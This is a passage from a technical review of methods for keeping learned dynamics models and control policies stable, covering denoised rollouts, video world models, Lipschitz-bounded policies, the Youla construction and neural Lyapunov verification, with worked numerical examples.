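The planning test used frozen Pendulum models and a planner that tries 32 random action sequences. Average returns (higher is better) were −713 without the consistency term, −756 with a weight of 0.8 and −768 with a weight of 1.2. The term showed no benefit, but with three models per setting and a spread of 62 in the returns without it, the results don't establish that it does harm. Asadi and colleagues found the best returns at an intermediate limit on the Lipschitz constant, but they trained the policy inside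 the model.

### Denoising during the rollout

Pedersen and colleagues correct the emulator's output without changing the emulator. They train a diffusion model, a network that removes Gaussian noise, on single snapshots of the real system. A second output of the same network estimates how much noise a state contains, and the method computes this estimate after each step of the rollout. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the method adds noise up to the estimated level and then removes it in small steps, which moves the state back towards realistic ones. The correction therefore responds to departures from the training data regardless of their cause.

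If the emulator's errors looked like Gaussian noise and the denoiser were perfect, each correction would bring the distribution of states closer to the true long-run distribution. Real errors are not Gaussian, and Pedersen and colleagues had to use brute-force search to find two thresholds for each pair of emulator and denoiser.

The tests used Kolmogorov flow and the two-layer fluid. Without denoising, the larger emulator of Kolmogorov flow showed errors after about 3,500 steps and had diverged by 5,000. With denoising, all 40 Kolmogorov rollouts and all 20 two-layer rollouts lasted 10,000 steps, and longer runs were still stable at 100,000. At 100,000 steps, the two-layer fluid had less kinetic energy than in the simulator.

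For the two-layer fluid, 100,000 steps is about 25 times as long as the two-step emulator lasted alone, but only two to five times as long as the discarded four-step emulator lasted. Corrections were rare, with about 140 denoising steps per 10,000 steps in the most efficient case. Checking for noise adds more computation, since each check takes 60% as much as an emulator step. The method also assumes that the long-run distribution doesn't change with time, so it would need an extension to handle seasons.

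### Coarse forecasts as inputs

*Hierarchical Implicit Neural Emulators* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an idea from numerical integration. For $\dot x = -10x$ and a time step of 0.3, the simplest explicit rule uses the slope at the start of the step and multiplies the state by $1 - 3 = -2$, so the state diverges. The implicit rule uses the slope at the end of the step and multiplies the state by $1/(1+3) = 0.25$. Using that slope normally requires solving an equation for the unknown next state.

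Their emulator replaces that solution with a forecast. Along with the next state $u$, it predicts coarse versions $z$ of the states two and three steps ahead, and these become inputs to the next step:

$$\big(\hat u_{n+1},\ \hat z^{(1)}_{n+2},\ \hat z^{(2)}_{n+3}\big) = f\big(u_n,\ z^{(1)}_{n+1},\ z^{(2)}_{n+2}\big).$$

The loss adds up the errors of all three outputs. On a 256 by 256 grid, the coarse versions are 8 and 32 times smaller in each direction. The network never solves the implicit equation, so it doesn't inherit the implicit rule's stability. It is an ordinary explicit map on a larger state. It is trained with the true coarse futures but runs on its own forecasts of them.

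The model still stayed stable for much longer than the alternatives tested on two-dimensional turbulence. From 100 starting states, 93% of its rollouts remained stable for 200,000 steps, ten times the length of the training sequence. The next best model, which received the two most recent states, reached 38%. A version with only one coarse forecast did no better, so the second forecast mattered. Jiang and colleagues counted a rollout as stable if its kinetic energy stayed within five standard deviations of the true mean, so a rollout could pass even if the flow was wrong in other ways. The alternatives were all variants of the same network, and none was a denoiser or a dissipative model.

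### Video world models

An interactive video model predicts the next frames from earlier frames and a player's actions. In teacher forcing, the standard training method, the earlier frames are always real. Diffusion forcing adds a different amount of noise to each frame and gives the network each noise level as input, so the model learns to use imperfect frames without having to rely less on clean ones.

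*Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) compared teacher forcing with diffusion forcing in billion-parameter models trained on recordings of bots playing the football game Rocket League. It measured realism by the Fréchet distance between the image statistics of generated and real frames, where lower is better. After four seconds, the distance was 32.5 with teacher forcing and 10.7 with diffusion forcing. Over five minutes, or 3,000 predictions, it stayed low with diffusion forcing and was about ten times higher with teacher forcing. Noise may not explain the whole difference, because diffusion forcing also trained on every frame of a clip, while teacher forcing trained on only one.

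The latent space also affected drift, which was 1.7 times as large when the researchers trained the image encoder from scratch instead of using a pretrained one. They suggest that pretrained features are smoother, so a slightly wrong latent state still decodes to a valid picture. Adding noise to past frames during the rollout made no difference for most encoders, but it prevented one from collapsing.

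Noise on real frames doesn't look like a model's own mistakes, so other methods train on the model's rollouts. A rollout may show a different but equally plausible future, so it can't be compared directly with the recording. Self-forcing instead trains the model so that the distribution of its clips matches that of a pretrained teacher. *ABot-World-0* (2026) extends this to longer rollouts with a longer-horizon teacher. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on the model's own rollouts.

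*LIVE* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on its own output without a teacher. The model generates a clip from real frames, then uses the clip and the actions in reverse order to recover those frames, which serve as the training target. Training started from a model that had stopped improving under diffusion forcing. After this training, the Fréchet distance on videos of house interiors and exteriors stayed near 10 from 32 to 200 frames, while the other methods deteriorated beyond 64.

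The paper describes this as bounded error accumulation, but its argument for a bound is informal. Accuracy against the true frames still fell from 18.1 decibels over the first 64 frames to 13.9 in the longest test, while diffusion forcing fell from 16.6 to 11.5. Reversal suits camera movements better than actions that can't be undone, although the method improved predictions for Minecraft too. Huang and colleagues did not test self-forcing because training a teacher exceeded their computing budget.

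A world model can generate realistic frames without simulating a consistent world. *WorldCycle* (2026) reports that even leading interactive models fail to return to the starting view after moving forward and then back, and that the same action can produce different displacements early and late in a rollout. It uses the return to the start as a reward for reinforcement learning. *StableWorld* (Yang et al., 2026) traces scene collapse to small drifts that accumulate within the scene. During the rollout, it drops degraded frames from the model's memory and keeps geometrically consistent ones.

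### The case for going without a proof

These methods don't require knowledge of the attractor's size or shape, and they apply to networks far larger than those in most of the experiments with proven bounds. They are also meant to keep states realistic, whereas a proven bound can be too loose to be useful, as with the random models of the last section. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026), a survey, lists noise and forcing methods among the main approaches to long video rollouts. Aurora simulated two years of weather without blowing up, although its design doesn't guarantee stability.

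However, this evidence comes from a finite number of runs. After forty rollouts without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. In the turbulence test, 93% of rollouts survived 200,000 steps, which is excellent for a study of that length, but if failures continue at the same rate, half the rollouts will have failed by about 1.9 million steps.

Such figures also apply only to the kinds of starting states and inputs that the researchers tried. A planner or a policy in training looks for actions with high predicted reward rather than choosing them at random. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* notes that researchers have seen controllers exploit compounding errors in the models used to train them.

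## How can stability be built into a control policy?

The methods so far constrain a model, any part of which the designer can change. A policy acts on a machine whose dynamics $f$ are fixed, so the designer can choose only $\pi$ in the closed loop $x(t+1) = f(x(t), \pi(x(t)))$. In a model, a projection layer can turn an outward velocity inward, but on the machine the motors have to do this, and their strength is limited. A guarantee for the closed loop therefore requires some knowledge of the machine. The simplest kind is an upper bound on how much the machine amplifies its input.

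### The small-gain condition

Suppose the machine receives the sum $e = d + u$ of a disturbance and the policy's action, and produces the output $y$, which the policy reads. Measure the size of a signal by the square root of its summed squares up to some time. If the machine's gain is at most $g$, the policy's gain is at most $k$ and everything starts at rest, then

$$\|e\| \le \|d\| + \|u\| \le \|d\| + k\|y\| \le \|d\| + kg\|e\|.$$

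When $kg < 1$, we can move the last term to the left and divide, which gives

$$\|y\| \le g\|e\| \le \frac{g}{1 - kg}\,\|d\|.$$

If a machine has gain 4 and its policy has gain 0.2, the product of the gains around the loop is 0.8, and the loop amplifies disturbances by a factor of at most $4/(1 - 0.8) = 20$.

The system $x(t+1) = 0.75x(t) + u(t)$ has gain 4, since a constant input of 1 drives it to 4. The policy $u = 0.2x$ raises the coefficient on $x(t)$ from 0.75 to 0.95, and a constant disturbance of 1 then drives the state to exactly 20. The policy $u = -0.2x$ has the same gain but lowers the coefficient to 0.55, so the state settles at about 2.2 under the same disturbance. The condition gives the same bound for both policies because, as in the earlier R2DN example, it does not take signs into account.

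A policy with $\pi(0) = 0$ and Lipschitz constant $k$ has a gain of at most $k$, so limiting the Lipschitz constant is one way to meet the condition. But the machine's own gain must also be finite, so the machine must already be stable. The system $x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)$ from the first section is not stable. With a policy of Lipschitz constant 0.1, a gap of size $\Delta$ between two trajectories grows at each step to at least $1.2\Delta - 0.1\Delta = 1.1\Delta$. To stabilise this system, feedback must subtract more than 0.2 times each deviation.

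The linear policy $u = -kx$ keeps the machine stable when $0.2 < k < 2.2$. If the sensor reading arrives one step late, the closed loop becomes $x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) - kx(t-1)$, which is stable only when $0.2 < k < 1$. An unstable machine therefore sets a minimum for the policy's Lipschitz constant, but delay is a reason to keep it low.

### Policies with a limited Lipschitz constant

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) tests such limits on two tasks. In the first, the policy swings a pendulum upright with a limited torque. The best policy switches abruptly between full torque in opposite directions, so a small measurement error can reverse the torque. With undisturbed measurements, an unconstrained network earned a reward of −153, and one with a limit of 4 earned −157. When the measurements were delayed by 0.1 seconds,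 or an adversary shifted the measured state by up to 0.11, only the policy with the limit kept the pendulum upright in the trajectories shown.

Tightening the limit to 3 made performance worse because, according to the paper, the optimal policy isn't smooth. An upright pendulum is also an unstable equilibrium, so a small enough limit would make it impossible to balance.

The second task was the video game Pong, where the best possible score is 21. The attack altered each image to change the network's output as much as possible. The table gives averages over four training runs.

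| Type of layer | Guaranteed limit | Highest amplification found | Score without attack | Smallest attack that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | 2.8 | −19.4 | never won |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Cayley | 10 | 9.0 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.9 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

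With sandwich layers, a limit of 10 lowered the score by about half a point and made the required attack more than ten times larger, but the same limit with spectral normalisation produced a policy that lost almost every point. Spectral normalisation gives each layer a norm of one, but the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most, so the network amplifies far less than its limit allows. Cayley layers avoid this problem by using orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector.

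The sandwich layer constrains the weights and the activation together:

$$g(x) = \sqrt2\,A^{\top}\Psi\,\sigma(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}Bx + b), \qquad AA^{\top} + BB^{\top} = I,$$

where $\Psi$ is diagonal with positive entries. We can check that its Lipschitz constant is at most one. For an input difference $\Delta x$, let $z$ be $\Psi$ times the resulting difference in the activations' outputs. Because the slopes lie between 0 and 1, $\|z\|^2 \le \sqrt2\,z^{\top}B\Delta x$. Writing $p = B^{\top}z$ gives

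$$\|\Delta g\|^2 = 2\|z\|^2 - 2\|p\|^2 \le 2\sqrt2\,p^{\top}\Delta x - 2\|p\|^2 = \|\Delta x\|^2 - \|\Delta x - \sqrt2\,p\|^2 \le \|\Delta x\|^2.$$

The matrix $\Psi$ cancels, so training can rescale each neuron freely, and a single layer's weights can have a norm above one. At a limit of 10, the Cayley networks came closer to the limit than the sandwich networks but were easier to beat. Barbara and colleagues therefore attribute the sandwich layer's advantage to the wider range of functions it can represent.

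These results concern rewards under perturbation, and limiting the network's Lipschitz constant does not guarantee that the closed loop is stable. The same applies to the guarantee in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025), which limits the constant globally for policies that copy an expert's recorded actions. If the constant is $L$, an observation error of at most $\epsilon$ changes the action by at most $L\epsilon$. A policy with $L = 0.1$ has this guarantee on the system $x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)$, but the state still diverges.

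A small Lipschitz constant can also be the wrong target. In many walking robots the policy chooses target angles, and a spring-like servo with stiffness $K_p$ pulls each joint towards its target. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, show that the stiffness felt from outside is

$$K_{\text{eq}} = K_p(I - \alpha J),$$

where $J$ is the derivative of the policy's action with respect to the joint angles and $\alpha$ scales the action. Take one joint with $K_p = 100$ and $\alpha = 1$. A policy that ignores the angle leaves the stiffness at 100, whereas a target that follows 60% of each displacement lowers it to 40. Reducing the Lipschitz constant to zero therefore can't make the robot softer than its servos.

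He and Nakamura limit $K_{\text{eq}}$ itself. For a single joint, the condition as printed caps it at the square root of the intended maximum, which is too strict when that maximum is above one. They report steadier walking, fewer oscillations and lower energy use. However, they enforce the condition only through a penalty on sampled states, so the policy can still violate it.

In *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead smooth the critic, the network that estimates future reward during training. Their method searches for the worst state near each observed one, trains the policy against it, and penalises the critic's gradient to make the search less erratic. They varied mass and friction between 0.2 and 1.8 times normal. On a simulated four-legged robot, the penalty helped when the body was light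 and friction high. On a cart with a pole, the worst-state search gave most of the benefit without the penalty. The method puts no limit on the policy, so the evidence for its benefits is purely empirical.

### The Youla construction

Engineers often have a controller that stabilises the machine. Adding a network's output to the controller's output can improve performance, but it also creates a second feedback loop that may be unstable. The Youla construction, developed for linear systems in the 1970s, avoids this by feeding the added part only the errors in a model's predictions.

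Let the machine be $x(t+1) = G(x(t), u(t)) + d(t)$, with $d$ an unknown disturbance. The controller contains a model $\hat G$, which predicts the next state as $\hat x(t+1) = \hat G(x(t), u(t))$. The policy is

$$u(t) = k(x(t)) + Q\big(\tilde x(t)\big), \qquad \tilde x(t) = x(t) - \hat x(t),$$

where $k$ is the existing controller and $Q$ is a learned system, possibly with memory. If the model is exact, $\tilde x(t+1) = d(t)$ whatever the policy does. $Q$ then has no influence on its own input, so there is no second loop. A stable $Q$ turns bounded disturbances into bounded actions, and the existing loop stays bounded if it is stable in the input-to-state sense.

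Take the unstable system $x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + d(t)$ with the existing controller $u = -0.5x$, and let $Q$ multiply its input by a number $q$. The closed loop is

$$x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) + q\,d(t-1) + d(t).$$

This is stable for every $q$. With $q = -0.7$, the policy removes each disturbance completely after one step. With $q = -50$, it can amplify disturbances about 165 times, so it is useless in practice, but it remains stable. Applying the factor of $-50$ directly to the state, with $u = -0.5x - 50x$, would give $x(t+1) = -49.3x(t) + d(t)$, which diverges.

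The stability depends on the model. If the true factor is 1.3 instead of 1.2, the prediction error becomes $0.1x(t-1) + d(t-1)$, and the loop through $Q$ returns:

$$x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.1q\,x(t-1) + q\,d(t-1) + d(t).$$

This is stable only for $-10 < q < 2$. The small-gain condition gives a safe range without that exact calculation. The existing loop amplifies $Q$'s output at most $1/(1 - 0.8) = 5$ times, and the model error passes on 0.1 of the result, so the product of the gains around the loop stays below one for any $|q| < 2$. An inexact model therefore requires a limit on $Q$'s gain, which must be tighter when the model error is larger.

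For linear systems, every stabilising controller can be written in this form, so the construction excludes no useful policy. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends it to nonlinear systems and uses a recurrent equilibrium network as $Q$. Because this network is contracting for any weights, ordinary gradient descent can train the policy while keeping it stable. This is useful when the reward doesn't favour stability or when training runs are too short to reveal a slow divergence. The paper tests both cases in simulation.

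If the sensors read only part of the state, an observer has to supply the prediction. Barbara and colleagues show that if the machine is also nonlinear and subject to unknown disturbances, the closed loop can lose contraction even when $Q$ contracts. The prediction error can then depend on the state as well as on the disturbance, so two runs with the same disturbance can receive different corrections. They prove the weaker property that the loop contracts in its response to known inputs and that its response to unknown inputs stays bounded.

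### A drone with a learned correction

*Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (Pries and Ryll, 2025) applies the construction to a quadrotor. The existing controller tracks a reference path, and a recurrent equilibrium network adds a correction to the commanded acceleration. The network receives the prediction error and the upcoming part of the path. Pries and Ryll trained it in simulation on 100,000 looping paths, then compared the combined controller with the existing controller alone and with predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every step.

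The table gives the average distance from the path in simulation, and the crash rate where the paper reports it. The two loops in the table require more thrust than the motors can produce.

| Test | Existing controller | Predictive control | With learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal loop | 2.39 m | 1.77 m | 1.42 m |
| Vertical loop | 5.47 m | 1.06 m | 1.19 m |
| 30% extra mass | 0.89 m, 7% | 0.78 m, 10% | 0.62 m, 0% |
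| Push of 15 newtons | 0.65 m, 7% | 0.71 m, 27% | 0.34 m, 3% |

The learned version, predictive control and the existing controller did about equally well on paths within the motors' limits and without disturbances. The learned version took 0.58 milliseconds per command, compared with about 3 for predictive control and less than 0.025 for the existing controller. On a real drone flying a racing path in strong wind, the learned version stayed closer to the path than the other two.

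A push of 15 newtons is about twice the drone's weight. Each test used 30 paths, so 3% is a single crash. The network was also trained with random pushes of up to 20 newtons, which probably accounts for part of its advantage in the last row. Pries and Ryll did not test an ordinary network added to the same controller, so the results don't show how much the Youla structure contributed. They found that training an end-to-end network was unstable unless they increased the difficulty gradually.

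The proof covers fewer conditions than these tests because it assumes an exact model and an existing loop that contracts. The tests with extra mass break the first assumption, and the paper gives no limit on the trained network's gain that would account for the model error. The second is also doubtful for large manoeuvres, because the motors can saturate and the classic result for geometric flight controllers guarantees convergence only from almost all orientations.

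### Learning the model and the policy together

If no stabilising controller exists yet, a designer can learn one along with the model. Requiring the model to be stable under every possible action would be too strict, because a real machine can be driven away from its equilibrium. Min, Richards and Azizan (2023), in *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability*, require it only under the learned policy $u^*$. Their method, CoILS, changes Manek and Kolter's projection to

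$$f^*(x,u) = \hat f(x,u) - \nabla V(x)\,\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\nabla V(x)^{\top}\hat f(x,u^*(x)) + \alpha V(x)\big)}{\|\nabla V(x)\|^2}.$$

The layer computes the correction at the policy's action and applies it to the prediction for every action.

The policy learns from prediction errors alone, without a reward. Suppose the true system is $\dot x = x + u$ and the free network $\hat f$ has learned it exactly. Take $V = x^2$, $\alpha = 1$ and the state $x = 1$. If the policy's action there is $-0.5$, the state moves outward at 0.5, so the layer subtracts 1 from the predicted velocity. The model then predicts a velocity of 0 for the action 0, but the observed velocity is 1. Changing the policy's action to $-1.5$ removes both the correction and the prediction error, so training pushes the policy towards actions that stabilise the true system.

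If no such actions exist, the guarantee still holds for the model, but the model becomes wrong. If the motor in this example is limited to actions between $-1$ and 1, the real state moves outward from $x = 2$ whatever the policy does, but the layer still makes the model's state return to zero.

The guarantee for the model also has a gap. Min and colleagues use an unrestricted network in $V$ instead of a convex one, and they keep the denominator above a small constant. $V$ can then have stationary points away from the equilibrium, and the condition must fail at those points. Min and colleagues saw no such points in most of their random initialisations.

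The tests of CoILS used three simulated systems with two-dimensional states: an oscillator, an inverted pendulum and a bicycle following a circle. Each system had 100,000 training samples with exact velocities. The learned policies brought the true systems to the equilibrium from the starting points shown, although the true pendulum's path differed noticeably from the model's. The paper describes the oscillator as stable without control, but the equation it prints is unstable at the origin, so the test was harder than the description suggests.

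*Learning Stabilizable Deep Dynamics Models* (Kashima, Yoshiuchi and Kawano, 2022) earlier used the same kind of projection for systems of the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$. It assumes that $g$, the effect of the action, is known, and learns only $f$, $V$ and the policy. The method needs more prior knowledge, but it can be trained on recordings made without any control input.

They also checked whether the policy would stabilise the true system. In the model, $V$ falls at a rate of at least $W(x)$, a function the user chooses. On the true system, the rate differs by at most $\|\nabla V\|$ times the model's error, so $V$ still falls wherever that product is below $W$. The learned policy worked on a simulated oscillator, but their version of this condition failed at 13 of 10,000 data points. With different settings for $V$ and $W$, the condition held at every point, but the control actions were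 much larger.

Kashima and colleagues conclude that the policy is guaranteed to stabilise the true system, but they check their stability condition only at the data points. The condition also replaces $\|\nabla V\|$ with an upper bound that doesn't shrink to zero at the equilibrium, while $W$ shrinks quadratically. The condition therefore fails close enough to the equilibrium unless the learned $f$ has exactly the correct derivative there. A grid of points can easily miss that small region.

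### Motions learned from demonstrations

In one common setting, the designer can shape the whole of $f$ after all. A person guides a robot arm through a movement, and a network learns the hand's velocity $\dot x = f(x)$ as a function of its position. The robot's built-in controller then makes the arm follow this velocity. The learned $f$ is a policy, but it is also mathematically a free-standing system, so the constructions for stable models apply to it directly. They guarantee that the commanded motion is stable, but the built-in controller must still track it.

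In *Scalable and Efficient Continual Learning from Demonstration*, Auddy, Hollenstein and colleagues (2023) use Manek and Kolter's projection so that the hand approaches the goal even from an unfamiliar start. A velocity that depends only on position can't reproduce a path that crosses itself, such as a handwritten "l", because the path has two directions at the crossing. They therefore give both the velocity network and $V$ a clock that rises from 0 to 1 during the movement. The clock reduced errors on a standard set of 26 drawn shapes and on seven handwritten letters.

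The clock weakens the proof, though. The Lyapunov condition now applies to the position and the clock together, and it requires $V$ to fall to zero, which happens only when both are zero. But the clock ends at one, so either the projection also changes the clock's speed or the condition must eventually fail. The evidence that the hand reaches the goal is therefore experimental. Auddy and colleagues started movements from new positions and ran them for longer than the demonstrations, and they report that the movements ended closer to the goal than with the other methods they tested.

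They also found that stability under every weight setting helps when a robot learns tasks one after another. A single network generates the motion policy's weights for each task, and learning a new task can change the weights it generates for older ones. An unconstrained policy may diverge when its weights change, but the projection still moves a stable policy towards its goal. In their experiments, the stable policies retained earlier tasks better, especially when the generating network was small. One such network learned nine tasks on a real robot arm, including pouring and folding a mat.

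## How can the stability of a trained policy be proved?

Kashima and colleagues checked their stability condition only at data points, but a proof has to cover every state in a region. If the designer knows the machine's equations or has a model to use instead, a solver can search the whole region for violations of the condition. The guarantee comes from this search, so the policy network needs no special structure.

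### Training against counterexamples

The usual method trains a policy $\pi$ and a candidate Lyapunov function $V$ together. In discrete time, the loss at a sampled state $x$ is

$$\max\big(0,\ V(f(x,\pi(x))) - V(x) + \delta\big),$$

which is zero when $V$ falls by at least the margin $\delta$ in one step. After some training, a quick search looks for states where $V$ fails to fall. The designer adds these counterexamples to the training data and trains again. When the quick search finds nothing more, a solver checks the region exhaustively. It either returns another counterexample, in which case training resumes, or establishes that there is none.

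We can follow the loop by hand for $x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + x(t)^3 + u(t)$ with the policy $u = -kx$, $V = x^2$ and the region $|x| \le 1$. With $k = 0$, the state $x = 1$ moves to 1.5, so $V$ rises from 1 to 2.25 and $x = 1$ is a counterexample. Training on it might raise $k$ to 0.6, which makes the next state $x^3 - 0.1x = (x^2 - 0.1)x$. The factor $x^2 - 0.1$ stays between $-0.1$ and 0.9 throughout the region. Its magnitude is below 1, so $V$ falls at every state in the region except zero, and the loop ends.

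For the quick search, *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) starts from random states and moves each one in the direction that increases the change in $V$, returning it to the region if it leaves. This method needs gradients, which almost vanish where a tanh activation saturates. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) therefore also offers a swarm search, which compares loss values without using derivatives.

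Training both networks from random weights often fails, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train the policy to copy a linear controller, computed from the equations linearised at the equilibrium. They then train $V$ for that policy, and finally train the two together. Even so, the loop may never end. This wouldn't show that the policy is unstable, since a different $V$ might have worked.

### From a falling V to a region of attraction

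Without control, the example becomes $x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + x(t)^3$, and

$$V(x(t+1)) - V(x(t)) = x^2\big[(0.5 + x^2)^2 - 1\big].$$

Away from zero, this is negative when $0.5 + x^2 < 1$, or $|x|$ is below about 0.707. The sublevel sets of $x^2$ are intervals centred on zero, so the largest one that fits is this whole interval, which is the proved region of attraction. It is also the entire true region of attraction, because the points $\pm 0.707$ are equilibria. From 0.70 the state goes to 0.693 and eventually to zero, while from 0.72 it goes to 0.733 and diverges.

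In two or more dimensions, $V$ can fall everywhere in a box even though trajectories leave the box. An example is the square with both coordinates between $-1$ and $1$, where $V = \|x\|^2$ and each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and shortens it by 5%. $V$ falls at every state except zero, but the corner $(1, 1)$ moves outside the square to $(0, 1.34)$. If the solver checked only the square, $V$ might rise outside it and the state might never return. The check proves only that the disc $\|x\| < 1$, the largest sublevel set that fits in the square, is safe. This disc fills 79% of the square, but a six-dimensional ball fills only 8% of its cube, so when the sublevel sets of $V$ are balls, most of the checked states can remain unproved.

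For a learned $V$, the designer has to compute the highest safe level. Ledesma Martin and Pauli surround the box with a shell too wide for any single step from the box to cross, and find the lowest value $c^*$ of $V$ in the shell. From a state in the box with $V < c^*$, the next state has an even lower $V$, so it can't be in the shell, where $V$ is at least $c^*$. It can't be beyond the shell either, so it is still in the box.

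*Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) puts this requirement into the training loss. The method lays a grid over the state space and counts a grid point as safe only if $V$ falls at every grid point with an equal or lower value of $V$. Training therefore enlarges the sublevel set, whereas a loss that only rewards a falling $V$ can enlarge the area where $V$ falls without enlarging the proved region.

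### How the solvers search

An exhaustive check divides the region into pieces and bounds the change in $V$ on each. In the uncontrolled example, take the piece from 0.3 to 0.5. The next state is at most 0.375, so $V$ is at least 0.09 before the step and at most 0.141 after it. These bounds leave open the possibility that $V$ rises. Splitting the piece at 0.4 gives bounds tight enough to show that $V$ falls throughout. In the lower half, $V$ is at least 0.09 before the step and at most 0.070 after it. In the upper half, it is at least 0.16 before and at most 0.141 after.

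The program dReal, a satisfiability solver over the real numbers, works this way. It looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions, and the designer uses it to search for a state that violates the Lyapunov condition. It accepts sines, tanh and other smooth functions, so the designer can enter the equations and networks as they are. If a piece becomes narrower than a set tolerance and the bounds still don't show whether it contains a violation, dReal reports a possible violation, which may be a false alarm. If dReal reports that no violation exists, that result is a proof. Hu and colleagues point out that for formulas with sines or tanh, whether a violation exists is undecidable on an unbounded region, so this kind of proof needs a bounded region.

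Mixed-integer programs represent a network of ReLU units exactly, using a binary variable for each neuron that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Within a small cell of the state space, many neurons never switch and need no such variable, but $m$ neurons that do switch can still produce up to $2^m$ combinations. The sine in a pendulum's equation can't be represented exactly in this way, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli replace it in each cell with linear upper and lower bounds and maximise the change in $V$ under those bounds. A negative maximum proves that $V$ decreases throughout the cell, while a positive one may only mean that the bounds were loose. If $V$ contains squares, the problem becomes nonconvex and quadratic, which generally takes longer to solve.

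Bound propagation with branching passes linear bounds through the network layer by layer. For example, if the input $v$ of a ReLU unit lies between $-1$ and 3, its output is at most $0.75(v + 1)$. Linear bounds account for the fact that $V$ before and after the step depends on the same state. The interval calculation above ignored this when it compared the lowest $V$ before the step with the highest $V$ after it. When the bounds are too loose, the program splits the piece or treats the on and off states of a neuron as separate cases. The best-known program of this kind, α,β-CROWN, handles ReLU, tanh and trigonometric functions and runs on graphics processors.

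All these methods need more computation as the dimension grows. Cutting every axis into 100 parts gives 10,000 pieces for two state variables and a trillion for six. Splitting only where the bounds are loose gives far fewer pieces, but in the worst case their number still grows exponentially with the dimension.

### The gap around the equilibrium

No piece that contains the equilibrium can pass a test that requires $V$ to fall, because $V$ doesn't change at the equilibrium. Pieces near it have to be small. In the uncontrolled example, the interval bounds prove a piece from $a$ to $b$ only if $0.5b + b^3 < a$, so $b$ has to be less than twice $a$. The pieces must keep getting smaller as they approach zero, and they never reach it, so designers leave a small ball around the equilibrium out of the search.

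Hu and colleagues use a separate argument for the omitted ball around the equilibrium. They linearise the closed loop at the equilibrium, find a quadratic Lyapunov function for the linear part, and calculate how close to the equilibrium the state must be for that function to keep decreasing despite the curvature of the dynamics. If the ball is small enough, every trajectory that enters it converges. This part of the argument is not a proof, because they estimate the maximum curvature from densely sampled states. In one of their two examples, the ball has a radius of 0.04 and the largest permissible radius is 0.0617, so the argument would fail if the true maximum curvature were about 1.5 times the largest sampled value.

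Ledesma Martin and Pauli omit the ball without a separate argument. Under further conditions, their result can show that the state gets close to the equilibrium and stays close, but not that it converges.

### Regions proved so far

Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested several forms of $V$ on an inverted pendulum and a vehicle that follows a circular path, each with two state variables. After the solver had proved stability in the training region, they tried to extend the proof outward one ring at a time, without retraining. The table gives averages over five training runs on a desktop processor, with areas measured in the plane of the two state variables.

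| System | Form of $V$ | Proved area | Area after adding rings | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | bi-Lipschitz network | 132 | 821 | 259 |
| Pendulum | fixed quadratic | 60 | 324 | 159 |
| Pendulum | convex network | 50 | 256 | 239 |
| Pendulum | ordinary network | 40 | 194 | 243 |
| Path following | bi-Lipschitz network | 13.6 | 24.2 | 156 |
| Path following | fixed quadratic | 12.1 | 55.8 | 73 |
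| Path following | convex network | 8.7 | 13.0 | 107 |
| Path following | ordinary network | 9.8 | 16.0 | 135 |

Harting and colleagues also use the bi-Lipschitz form, and the convex form resembles Manek and Kolter's. On the pendulum, the area proved stable with the bi-Lipschitz form was more than twice the area proved with a fixed quadratic function. On the path-following task, the quadratic function did almost as well at first and more than twice as well after the rings were added, in half the time, so a learned $V$ is not always worth using. The pendulum was also an easy case because the motor can lift it from any angle. The motor can exert a torque of 6 newton-metres, while gravity exerts at most 0.74 with the stated mass and length.

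For the pendulum, the solver checked a square with an area of 576, but even with the best form of $V$, it proved only 23% of that square safe. A tighter limit on how unevenly the network may stretch distances makes the network's sublevel sets rounder. With one run per setting, the tightest limit gave an area of 1,511 after the rings, compared with 232 for the loosest.

Hu and colleagues worked with three state variables, without assuming that the equations were fully known. The designer lists possible terms, and recorded data determine their coefficients. They used 300 noise-free samples to identify the Lorenz system with a control input, then trained a policy to hold it at the origin, which is an unstable equilibrium. dReal confirmed the condition for all states with coordinates between $-1$ and 1, outside a ball of radius 0.1. The policy can therefore keep a state near the origin from escaping,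 but the proof doesn't cover a state already on the attractor, because the chaotic motion of the uncontrolled system ranges over tens of units.

Their second system is an iron ball held up by an electromagnet with a limited voltage, and they use 50 samples. A final tanh in the policy keeps the voltage within its limits for any weights, so the solver doesn't have to check those limits. The checked box covers air gaps from 5.5 to 8.5 millimetres.

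### Regions of attraction under noise

When random disturbances act on a system, $V$ can't fall on every path, and the condition is that it falls on average. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, consider $dX = f(X)\,dt + \sigma(X)\,dB$, where $B$ is Brownian motion and the noise vanishes at the equilibrium. The average rate of change of $V$ is

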